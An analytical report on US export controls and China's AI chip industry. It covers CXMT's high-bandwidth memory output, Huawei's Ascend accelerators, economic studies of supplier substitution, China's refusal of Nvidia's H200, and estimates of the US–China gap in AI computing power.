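| 2027 (planned) | Huawei's memory for the 960DT | HBM4 | About 1 generation, 3 years |

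The leading HBM makers are still advancing. Samsung said in July 2026 that it had expanded sales of HBM4 and sent customers samples of its successor, HBM4E.

CXMT also has a commercial reason to expand HBM production slowly. A wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and the worldwide memory shortage has made ordinary DRAM very profitable. CXMT's operating margin was about 70 percent in the first quarter of 2026. The prospectus for its July 2026 share listing in Shanghai includes plans to spend 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.1 billion) on production lines and DRAM research, but doesn't mention HBM.

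Wang and colleagues expect government pressure to shift CXMT's priorities toward HBM. They estimate that CXMT used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and they forecast about 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. The 2028 figure would be 12 percent of the world's HBM wafers, but CXMT's share of working stacks would be smaller unless its yields catch up.

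### Huawei's own memory

Huawei designed the memory for the Ascend 950 itself. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* names the two types as HiBL 1.0, the slower memory, used in the 950PR, and HiZQ 2.0, used in the 950DT. Huawei has not named the manufacturer, and The Straits Times reports that the company has released few production details. CXMT is the most likely manufacturer of both. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR has no HBM, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic to be HBM.

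The 950DT's memory has better specifications than anything CXMT has sold under its own name. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DTs shipping in 2026 have 96 GB in four stacks, rather than the 144 GB of the top version. At 4 terabytes a second for the whole chip, each stack would supply 1 terabyte a second, between standard HBM3 and HBM3E.

Huawei's next-generation chip, the 960DT, will reportedly have 288 GB of memory and 9.6 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, exactly what eight twelve-layer HBM3E stacks would provide. If Huawei builds it that way, each chip will need twice as many stacks as a 96 GB 950DT and three times as much memory. The extra layers also make each stack harder to assemble. China's HBM output would have to grow a great deal just to keep the number of accelerators the same.

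### The tools for making HBM

CXMT makes the DRAM dies with ASML's immersion machines and other tools from American and Japanese suppliers. Turning the dies into stacks takes additional equipment, most of which China can still import. The table is based on Epoch AI's list, which includes tools for hybrid bonding. Hybrid bonding joins copper pads directly, without solder, and will probably be important for future generations of HBM.

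| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Export-controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching holes through the silicon | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam Research's tools only |
| Lining the holes and filling them with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Grinding wafers thin | DISCO, Accretech | Limited restrictions |
| Cutting wafers into dies | DISCO, Panasonic | No |
| Hybrid bonding | EV Group, Besi, Applied Materials | No |
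| Checking alignment and finding defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

Most HBM today is bonded with solder, and the best machines for doing this are restricted. Patel and colleagues think the restriction matters little, because older machines can do the same work more slowly without adding much to the cost.

The United States has not put CXMT on its Entity List. Grunewald and Akula attribute this to lobbying by Japan on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which gets a large share of its revenue from China. Citing one analysis, they write that CXMT has probably stockpiled enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, but would then struggle to expand or move to newer generations. Listing CXMT alone would also leave gaps, since Chinese packaging firms such as JCET and Tongfu are building their own stacking lines, and Naura and other Chinese toolmakers are developing equipment to assemble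 HBM.

Yield figures from Wang and colleagues suggest that CXMT loses more in making the dies than in stacking them, although the researchers call stacking the main obstacle. Nearly two-thirds of the dies fail, while assembly ruins 30 percent of the stacks. If those figures are right, controls on ordinary DRAM equipment may hold back China's HBM more than controls on stacking tools do. CXMT's next DRAM process doesn't strictly require EUV, since Micron made an equivalent without it, but using multipatterning instead will make good yields harder to reach.

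### Memory or logic

Estimates of how many accelerators Chinese HBM could support in 2026 differ by more than a factor of two. In February, Grunewald and Akula's best guess was about 600,000. They based it on 7 million memory "dies", but that figure gives their estimate only if they meant whole stacks. Seven million stacks is more than three times the 2 million that Patel and colleagues expected. CXMT's later delays and poor yields support the lower estimates.

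Even Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 may be too high. The group assumes that five months pass between starting a memory wafer and finishing an accelerator, so HBM wafers started after July would be too late for accelerators finished in 2026. In October, CXMT was still preparing for limited production of HBM3E. The estimate could still be right if CXMT was already making Huawei's custom memory on a separate production line.

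Logic chips are easier for China to get than HBM. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate that SMIC's advanced capacity will reach 60,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. At a 40 percent yield, 10,000 wafers a month would be enough for 1.9 million 910Cs a year, more than all the Ascends Huawei is making. At 20 percent, Huawei would need about 16,000 wafers a month for 1.5 million chips, or about a quarter of SMIC's capacity. In the 2025 trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC.

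Prices also point to a memory shortage. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 percent in September 2026 as memory costs rose. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that Cambricon's latest sales fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened, though a shortage of logic chips could also have contributed.

TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026) describes China's access to advanced logic and packaging as severely constrained too, so more HBM alone would not remove every limit on its AI chip production. Chip designers could stretch scarce HBM by pairing each gigabyte with more computing power, but they would then need more wafers from SMIC.

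Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. The weaker performance of Huawei's chips would then account for more of its gap with Nvidia. The forecast assumes that CXMT raises its yields and more than triples its HBM wafer output in two years, which would be easier if it can keep buying foreign tools after its stockpile runs out.

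## How much of the substitution the controls caused

China's chip industry has advanced a long way since 2019 and would have advanced without export controls too. The controls probably caused much of the switch by Chinese buyers to Chinese suppliers. They had much less to do with the ambition to build up those suppliers, and they held back some of the companies they hit. Economists have measured such effects for individual firms, but mostly for older or narrower controls than the ones Washington imposed in 2022.

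### What could count as evidence

Chinese suppliers had about 6 percent of China's market for chipmaking equipment in 2020, about 10 percent in 2022 and perhaps 20 to 30 percent in 2025. How much of the 2025 share the October 2022 controls caused depends on how fast the suppliers would have grown without them. If their share had kept rising by two percentage points a year, it would have reached 16 percent, and the controls could account for up to almost half of the actual share. If it had kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would have reached about 21 percent, and the controls might account for none of the actual share. The 2020 and 2022 figures fit both assumptions.

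A better method, called difference-in-differences, is to compare firms subject to an export control with similar firms that are not. Suppose the first group goes from 10 patents a year to 20, while the second goes from 10 to 16. Economists would attribute the extra four patents a year to the export control, provided that patenting would have grown equally in both groups without it.

In China, US export controls usually affect even the firms they don't cover, which biases comparisons between covered and uncovered firms. The memory maker YMTC began removing American technology in 2019, before any significant US control covered it, so a study that used YMTC for comparison would understate the controls' effect. Subsidies can cause the opposite error. If the Chinese government moves research money to blacklisted firms from other firms, the blacklisted firms will appear to respond strongly even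 though the country spends no more in total.

Timing also helps show how much of the substitution the controls caused, since a control can't have caused growth that came before it unless firms expected it. Another useful sign is whether buyers return to the foreign product after a government lifts a control.

### A trend that began before the controls

Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, looked at how much Chinese inventors draw on American science. They searched earlier research papers from around the world for the scientific phrases used in the titles and abstracts of 6.7 million Chinese patents. In 2000, papers produced in China accounted for 1 percent of the matches and American papers for 32 percent. By 2025, China's share had risen to 26 percent and America's had fallen to 17 percent.

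China now publishes so many papers that a phrase is likely to appear in one of them even if it originated elsewhere, so Chen and Esposito also traced each phrase to the country that first published it. Among phrases less than ten years old, the share that originated in China rose from 7 to 46 percent. Among older phrases, China's share was still only 3 percent in 2025, compared with 41 percent for the United States. Chinese inventors still build on old American ideas, but those ideas have long been in textbooks and papers that anyone can read.

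China's share of the matches overtook America's in 2021, only two years after Huawei's listing. By then China had closed a gap of 31 percentage points, so most of the change almost certainly came before the chip controls. This is evidence against the view that American pressure made Chinese research self-reliant. However, the study has no comparison group, so it can't rule out that the controls sped up the last part of the trend.

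Chen and Esposito conclude that Washington is basing policy on leverage it no longer has. That conclusion fits restrictions on scientific exchange, which are their subject, better than it fits chipmaking. Chinese semiconductor patents now draw more on Chinese papers than on American ones, but much of what ASML and Zeiss know has never appeared in a paper, and SMIC still can't print a 7 nm chip without an imported lithography machine.

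### The 2007 rule and the eighteen products left out

The best evidence that controls can cause innovation comes from a 2007 Bureau of Industry and Security rule. It required licences for certain civilian products if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. A draft of the rule covered 77 categories of goods, but officials dropped 18 after a review. The remaining 59 included some semiconductors.

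In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 and compared them with firms that had imported only products in the 18 dropped categories.

The rule clearly reduced affected firms' imports of the controlled goods. Their imports from the United States fell by 89.5 percent relative to the earlier average, and their imports from the whole world fell by 55.4 percent, so other foreign suppliers did not make up for the lost US supply. The firms then increased their research spending by 49.1 percent and patent applications by 41.3 percent, again compared with the other group. The effects appeared quickly and grew over time.

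Chinese companies that already supplied the controlled goods responded even more strongly. Their patent applications in the controlled technologies rose by 361 percent, probably from a small base, while their other patenting did not change significantly. This is the mechanism that critics of the controls describe, in which buyers who lose their American suppliers turn to Chinese ones, giving those companies a reason to improve.

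The two groups of products differed. Officials decided what to drop mainly by asking how useful each item was to the military, how much of it American firms exported and whether China could get it elsewhere. The controlled goods were therefore probably the ones Beijing most wanted to make at home anyway, and the State Council had published its plan to cut reliance on foreign technology only a year earlier. Liu and colleagues allow for firms' earlier growth and patenting, and for differences between Chinese counties in each year. They also find that the response came mostly from firms not owned by the state, which makes a government programme a less likely explanation. The controls probably did cause a large part of the increase.

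The value of the increase is harder to judge, because a firm can patent an etching method years before it sells an etcher that a fab will trust. The 2007 rule also left Chinese engineers free to work with American companies and buy most American equipment, so firms that lost access to one product still had nearly everything else they needed to develop a replacement.

### Companies on the Entity List

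The Entity List is much harsher on a company than the 2007 rule was, because it can cut off almost all American goods, software and technology at once. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), matched Chinese firms that Washington put on the list between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms that had similar patent records. It found that listing reduced a firm's patents by 9.9 percent, or by 14 percent after adjusting for quality.

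The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Those firms lost their partners as well as their suppliers. Listed firms without such partners patented somewhat more than before. The companies with the most valuable patents in their industries also suffered less, which suggests that controls do the least damage to research at firms that are already strong.

Cao and colleagues also found that patenting by unlisted companies fell in fields that use the technologies of listed firms but rose slightly in fields that supply them. This matches the 2007 result, in which suppliers of the missing goods gained the most.

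Listing also shrinks companies, generally without bankrupting them. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), a study for the American research organisation MITRE, uses financial records of private and publicly traded firms from 2012 to 2024. It estimates that listing cut revenue by 58 percent, assets by 36 percent and employment by 33 percent, with no significant effect on solvency. Some of the lost business may have moved to new sister companies, but the data can't show whether it did.

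Studies disagree on whether research spending rose. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no increase among listed firms between 2015 and 2022. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* covers nearly the same years and reports that research spending and patents rose significantly at listed firms. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that research intensity rose 16.58 percent in the following year and attributes part of the rise to government subsidies.

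Research intensity can mislead here because it usually means research spending divided by revenue, so it rises when revenue falls faster than research spending. If listing cuts a firm's revenue from 100 to 42, as in the MITRE estimate, and the firm halves its research budget from 10 to 5, its research intensity rises by nearly a fifth, from 10 to about 12 percent. The studies cover different companies, so this may not be the explanation, but spending and working products are better measures than intensity.

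This research also covers the early listings better than the recent ones. Washington added an average of 50 Chinese companies a year between 2019 and 2022, then 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. Most of these studies use data that end before that increase.

### Who took the lost business

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tracked the customers and suppliers of US and Chinese companies. Chinese firms on US control lists dropped American suppliers and added new Chinese ones. Their total number of suppliers hardly changed, but the Chinese share rose. Non-US companies that already sold to these firms also gained revenue, especially companies from US-allied countries.

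American suppliers did not find replacement customers so easily. In the three years after a control, they formed no significant number of new relationships with customers at home or in friendly countries. They also stopped supplying some Chinese customers that the controls did not target, probably because they feared those customers would pass goods on to targeted firms. This opened more of the market to Chinese suppliers than the controls required.

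On average, an affected American supplier lost 2.5 percent of its stock market value, or $857 million, within 20 trading days. Across 156 suppliers that came to about $130 billion. Their revenue later fell by 8.6 percent and their workforce by 6.6 percent. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in capital spending. They did not report a result for research budgets, which matter more to critics' argument that lost sales will weaken American innovation.

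This is good evidence that controls cause buyers to switch suppliers, but weak evidence that the new suppliers are any good, since a count of relationships doesn't measure the quality of the Chinese components.

Chinese AI developers may also be substituting software for hardware. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, studied how often programmers copied the code of language-model projects in the weeks around four American policy announcements, three of them export controls. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 among developers classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those classed as American. They call this an association, and it is a loose one, because they sorted developers by the time of day they were active, which probably counts many people in Europe and the rest of Asia as Chinese, and because AI was changing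 so quickly that other events in the same weeks could have affected copying. Chinese researchers have also published relatively more on making models cheaper to run since the 2022 controls, as one would expect if they were short of chips.

### Models in which strict controls backfire

Economic models can show when an export control would backfire, but the results depend on the modeller's assumptions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a model by Yoon and co-authors, published in an engineering management journal, in which very strict controls backfire.

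Fixed costs are one reason this could happen. A buyer pays to develop a substitute once, however many units it goes on to use, so it will develop one only if the restriction is severe. In this invented example, the buyer looks ten years ahead and a substitute takes three years to develop. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| | Mild restriction | Strict restriction | Strict restriction that also covers tools |
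|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly loss while dependent | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ten-year cost of staying dependent | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Cost of developing a substitute | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Ten-year cost with a substitute | 15 | 21 | 33 |
| Cheaper choice | Stay dependent | Develop | Stay dependent |

Under the mild restriction, the buyer stays dependent and the denying country keeps its leverage for the whole decade. The strict restriction ends that leverage after three years. Lifting it would not easily restore the leverage, because the buyer has already paid for its substitute and can't recover that money by returning to the foreign product. But the strict restriction costs the buyer more than twice as much over the ten years as the mild one. Whether it has backfired depends on whether the denying country wanted to delay the buyer or keep it as a customer.

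The result reverses if the control also makes the substitute harder to develop. In the last column, the denying country also withholds tools, which doubles the development cost, and the buyer gives up on the substitute. The buyer would also stay dependent under the ordinary strict restriction if the substitute took nine years to develop instead of three. So the argument applies better to etching tools than to EUV machines.

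The example also assumes that the buyer pays for the substitute and cares only about money. Beijing has paid much of the cost since long before 2019, for security as well as profit. If the state covers all 12 billion, the buyer's own ten-year cost with a substitute under the mild restriction falls to 3 billion, so even the mild restriction will lead it to switch. Mild controls can therefore preserve dependence only if the other government doesn't subsidize a substitute enough to make switching worthwhile.

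*A Model of the Chip War* (Park 2021) gives a different reason for controls to backfire. When a government stops its best firms from selling at a chokepoint, weaker firms that could not have competed with them enter the market. The sanction then fails unless nearly all existing and new suppliers cooperate. The New York Fed results fit this model well, since both Chinese and allied firms picked up business that American firms lost. The model describes 2019 better than it describes EUV today, because allied governments have since restricted much more of the most advanced equipment.

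### China's response to the H20 and H200

Washington has since loosened the controls, allowing Nvidia to sell the H20 in China again in summer 2025 and the much stronger H200 from the following winter. If the controls had been the main reason Chinese buyers stayed away from Nvidia, sales should have recovered.

The controls caused little of the substitution. Beijing told companies to avoid the H20. *Two Can Play at That Game*, by the newsletter writer Jordamøn (2026), reports that Chinese customs officers received instructions to block the H200 in January 2026, the same month that the US Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on the chip. The two governments' terms also conflicted. Washington required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told firms to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad. In April, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had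 earned nothing from H200 sales in China.

A little trade followed. Nvidia's first shipments were tiny, although Washington had approved licences for almost 900,000 AI chips by mid-November.

By refusing the H200, China gives up a chip about twice as fast as the best Ascend. Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products, and some have paid smugglers for them. The resistance to buying them comes mainly from the state. Jordamøn reports that Shanghai and other cities had begun to require state-owned data centres to buy more than half their chips from Chinese suppliers, much like Beijing's rule for chipmaking equipment.

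This suggests that selling chips to China no longer stops it from replacing them with its own. Even without Beijing's resistance, H200 sales would probably have little effect on Huawei's output for now. Huawei already sells every Ascend it can make, and a memory shortage limits production. Imports might lower its prices and would give developers less reason to rewrite their software for Ascend, but they would not leave its suppliers without work.

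The episode can't show what would have happened if Nvidia had been free to sell its best chips in China since 2019. By the time Washington made its offer, Huawei had a working range of accelerators and Chinese developers had spent years adapting to them. The offer was also worse than ordinary trade. It covered an older chip, came with a 25 percent cut for the US government and a cap on volume, and could disappear with the next change of policy. In Jordamøn's view, Chinese planners had learned from each American reversal not to rely on American chips. If so, the controls helped to cause the refusal, and lifting them did not remove the planners' distrust. Beijing may also be holding out for better terms.

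In the 2025 trade talks, China asked the US to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs to build its Ascend chips. China later turned away Nvidia's H200, which competes with Ascend. This fits a policy of import substitution, in which a government wants foreign inputs for its own industry and protection from foreign finished products. US limits on Nvidia's sales provide some of that protection without China having to block imports itself, while the limits on memory and tools hinder China's chip industry.

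### What Huawei and Nvidia say

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has thanked the United States for its pressure. He may well mean it, because the controls removed Huawei's strongest competitor from its home market and gave Chinese customers a reason to accept a slower chip. He also has a reason to sound grateful, since Huawei would like Washington to think the controls are futile. But Huawei's gain is not the same as China's. The founder of DeepSeek, which buys chips, called the embargo his company's main problem.

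Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told Chinese leaders in February 2025 that the aim was 70 percent self-sufficiency in chips by 2028. Made in China 2025 had already set a target of 70 percent by 2025. If Ren was measuring the same thing, he was repeating the old target with a deadline three years later. His statement would then be weak evidence of how much the controls have spurred China on, though people often quote it as a sign of that.

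Nvidia has argued for years that the controls help its Chinese rivals. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years. IDC's figure for 2025 is similar, at 55 percent. The fall shows that Nvidia lost customers because of the controls, but not that Huawei's chips are better than they would have been without them, which is the part of the argument that matters to Washington. Rene Haas, who runs the chip designer Arm, which would also like to sell more in China, has similarly said that the limits force "other ecosystems to grow up", as Liu and colleagues record.

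Both critics and defenders of the controls can have a stake in the debate. Castro, who argues against the controls in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026), is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose supporters include corporations. Gina Raimondo said in 2024 that the controls were working, but she ran the department that wrote them.

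Xu's admissions that Ascend chips are slower than imported ones and that Huawei can't meet demand deserve more weight because they go against his interest in selling the chips. They suggest that the controls have brought Huawei more customers than it can supply.

### What denial took away

Defenders of the controls make two replies to the charge that the controls created a competitor. One is that China's effort was already under way. Beijing's plans and its main investment fund are years older than the controls, Naura grew faster before October 2022 than after it, and Huawei announced the Ascend line the year before Washington blacklisted the company. All of this is true, but it explains China's intentions better than its results, because Chinese fabs largely resisted domestic tools until they could no longer count on foreign ones.

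The other reply is that the controls deny Chinese firms things they need to improve. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours the controls, argues that their purpose was always to slow China's progress, and that computing power is now the main constraint on its AI developers. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* opposes the controls but agrees that they have bought time. The World Bank result gives this reply some empirical support, since the firms whose patenting fell were the ones that lost American research partners.

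Huawei's record supports it too. The first Ascend, which TSMC made, beat its Nvidia rival on stated specifications. The successor arrived about three years after Huawei lost access to TSMC and only matched an Nvidia chip from 2020. With continued access to TSMC and South Korean memory, Huawei would probably be selling a much better accelerator today than the Ascend 950.

That better chip would have left China more dependent on foreign factories. SMIC would have had less reason to push its DUV machines to 7 nm and beyond, CXMT would have faced less pressure to make high-bandwidth memory, and Chinese fabs would have bought fewer domestic tools. The controls therefore seem to have made China's AI chips worse but its chip industry more self-sufficient.

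## How the gap in total AI computing power is changing

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power. Including smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres, they had access to about 14 percent. The share they own has been falling, and Huawei adds far less computing power each year than Nvidia does. Yet the best Chinese AI models are only a few months behind the best publicly available American models.

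### From chips to compute

Installed compute is the total a country's companies have in place at a given time, and yearly additions are what they install in one year. A country can add a lot of compute and still fall behind. If its companies have 10 of the world's 100 units and add 10 more in a year when the world adds 200, the country's stock doubles but its share drops from 10 percent to less than 7.

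CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, which uses data from SemiAnalysis, forecast that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. CSIS acknowledges that the gap in computing power is larger than the gap in chip numbers because American companies have better chips.

To compare chips, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiply by the number of chips. Nvidia's H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's speed, so a million H20s count as about 150,000 H100s. This table converts CSIS's forecast for China, using average speeds calculated from the chip counts in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*.

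| Chips in China | CSIS's forecast (millions) | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 and H800 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Nvidia H20 and similar | 1.90 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 1.90 | 0.56 | 1.06 |
| Total | 4.59 | 0.41 | 1.86 |

The United States had far more than three times as much AI computing power as China. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. That is more than seven times the Chinese total in the table. CSIS's forecast for China was also too high. ChinaTalk later counted about 240,000 A800s and H800s and 1.25 million Ascends.

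H100-equivalents ignore memory bandwidth, so they understate the value of the H20, which may be better than an H100 at running models for users. They are also based on peak speeds, which overstates the performance of Huawei's chips. The Ascend 910C's peak speed is about 77 percent of the H100's, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed only 60 percent as well, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

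### Owned, smuggled and rented compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns the chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold. It draws on company accounts, capital spending and analysts' research. It puts the Chinese share at just over 5 percent, or about 1 million of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Google alone owns about 5 million.

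ChinaTalk's estimate for China is much higher, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. About 460,000 of these come from legally imported chips and 700,000 from Huawei's, which together roughly match Epoch AI's total. The rest is compute that Epoch AI left out: 200,000 from other Chinese chip designers, 450,000 from smuggled chips and just over a million that Chinese companies rent abroad.

| Estimate | What it measures | Date | China | Comparison |
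|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of accelerators (forecast) | End of 2025 | 4.6 million | US: 14.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Compute that companies own, without smuggled chips | End of 2025 | Just over 5% of the world's | Five US companies: 71% |
| ChinaTalk | Compute that companies own, smuggle or rent | About the end of 2025 | 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8–4.8 million) | World: about 20 million |
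| Epoch AI | Performance of GPU clusters, by location | May 2025 | 15% | US: about 75% |

Other measures also put China's share above 5 percent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data and puts it at about 11 percent in gigawatts. China's share is higher in power than in compute because its chips are less efficient. Chinese official figures are closer to Epoch AI's. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official total of 788 exaflops at 16-bit precision for June 2025 and an IDC projection of 1,037 exaflops, or about 1.05 million H100-equivalents, for the end of the year.

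A second ChinaTalk study, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimated how much compute Chinese companies needed to train models and serve users. It concluded that 558,000 H100-equivalents in regular use would be enough. It assumed that only 20 percent of installed chips were working at any given time, which gives an installed total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

The two ChinaTalk studies were independent, but their agreement is weak evidence because the second estimate depends heavily on the assumption that 20 percent of the chips were working. The estimate would fall to 1.9 million if 30 percent were working and rise to 5.6 million if 10 percent were. A rate as low as 20 percent is also hard to reconcile with Chinese developers' complaints that they don't have enough compute.

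Rented compute is the most uncertain part of the first estimate, ranging from 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Much of it is in Southeast Asia, including a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. The US rule of November 2026 targets this access. If the rule ended all of it, China's total would fall by more than a third. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba has warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad.

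Smuggling estimates also differ. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is higher than ChinaTalk's 450,000, partly because Epoch AI thinks more of the chips were Nvidia's powerful Blackwells. Indictments and news reports describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of missing or diverted chips. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists detect 10 to 80 percent of smuggling, and most of the uncertainty in its estimate comes from that range.

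*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, a rough allowance that includes servers and cooling, this would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is well above Epoch AI's central estimate but within its range, and the total probably includes chips that arrived in 2026.

### Is the gap widening?

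The gap in installed compute widened through 2025. The share owned by the five American companies rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, while China's share fell. Epoch AI estimates that the world's installed compute tripled in 2025.

Whether China's share of the world's AI computing power falls in 2026 could depend on imports. The world added about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, 2.7 times as many as the year before. If additions grow by the same factor again, the world will have about 56 million by the end of 2026. Chinese companies started 2026 with about 1 million. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100-equivalents and estimates that Huawei accounts for 80 percent of China's AI compute production, so all Chinese chipmakers together would make about 1.1 million. Without imports, Chinese companies would then have less than 4 percent of the world's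 stock. If they also received 900,000 H200s, roughly the number of AI chips that Washington has licensed for them, their share would stay at about 5 percent.

It is unclear how much computing power Nvidia is already selling in China. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports IDC's figures for the first half of 2026. They put Nvidia ahead of Huawei, which counts against Eric Xu's claim that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia, at least for those months. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) puts the totals at 678,000 Nvidia chips and 572,000 Huawei chips. But Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China by April, and IDC's figures don't show which models it shipped. If all the Nvidia chips were H20s, they added only about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The same number of H200s would have added 678,000, about twice as much as Huawei's chips.

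Huawei's yearly output is also shrinking relative to Nvidia's for now. The table shows Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's, measured in compute. The Council on Foreign Relations made its projections in December 2025. Its high case assumes Huawei makes twice as many chips as in the median case.

| Year | Council on Foreign Relations, high case | Council on Foreign Relations, median case | Epoch AI, all sources of memory | Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only |
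|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5% | Under 3% | – | – |
| 2026 | 4% | Under 3% | Under 4% | About 0.5% |
| 2027 | 2% | 1% | – | – |
| 2028 | – | – | – | About 1% |

The high case has been more accurate so far. The last column shows the case without foreign HBM. It is too pessimistic as a forecast because it leaves out the Ascend 950PR, which doesn't appear to need HBM. Adding the 950PRs that Huawei plans to ship in 2026 would raise that year's figure to about 2 percent.

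The ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's could start to rise towards 2030. In an optimistic scenario, Epoch AI assumes that China increases the number of wafers it uses for HBM 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, equal to 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. If Nvidia's output doubled between 2028 and 2030, Huawei's 2030 output would be 6 to 9 percent of Nvidia's.

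Smuggled memory could help Huawei sooner, but only to a limited extent. Even if Huawei spent more than $40 billion to smuggle in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, it would produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia. SMIC's yield matters less than memory now, but it will matter more if HBM becomes plentiful.

Huawei's position is somewhat better when measured by memory bandwidth. Using only Chinese HBM, it would supply 1.4 percent as much total bandwidth as Nvidia in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028.

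Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei's total output, like its chips, to stay about four years behind Nvidia's until 2030. Europe 2031 is more optimistic about China as a whole. It assumes that China's share of the world's AI compute will rise to about 15 percent by 2031, in line with unpublished work by the AI Futures Project. IDC projects that China will have 2,782 exaflops in 2028, or about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This looks too low, because China would pass that total in 2027 if its chipmakers add 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and at least as many the year after.

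Large imports would change these projections more than any likely improvement in Chinese factories. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that 3 million H200s delivered in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on data centres as their Chinese competitors, and the Council cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that this would rise to nine times by 2027 as Chinese spending stayed largely flat. Chan reports, however, that Alibaba's capital expenditure rose 60 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to $7.6 billion.

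### Why Chinese models are only months behind

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the best ones are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka put the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models in December 2026. The gap is wider in some fields, including cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October.

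Other assessments are similar. CEPA's *From Washington to Veldhoven* (2026), an account of a private meeting of industry and policy experts, puts the US lead at six to eight months. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judge the G7 countries and their partners dominant in chips and cloud computing but only level with China in AI models. These comparisons rely largely on public models, so they may understate the lead of American laboratories that have stronger models in-house.

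If compute alone determined performance, Chinese models would be further behind than they are. The compute used to train a leading model has grown about 4.2-fold a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. At that rate, a developer with one-eighth of the leader's compute would be about 17 months behind.

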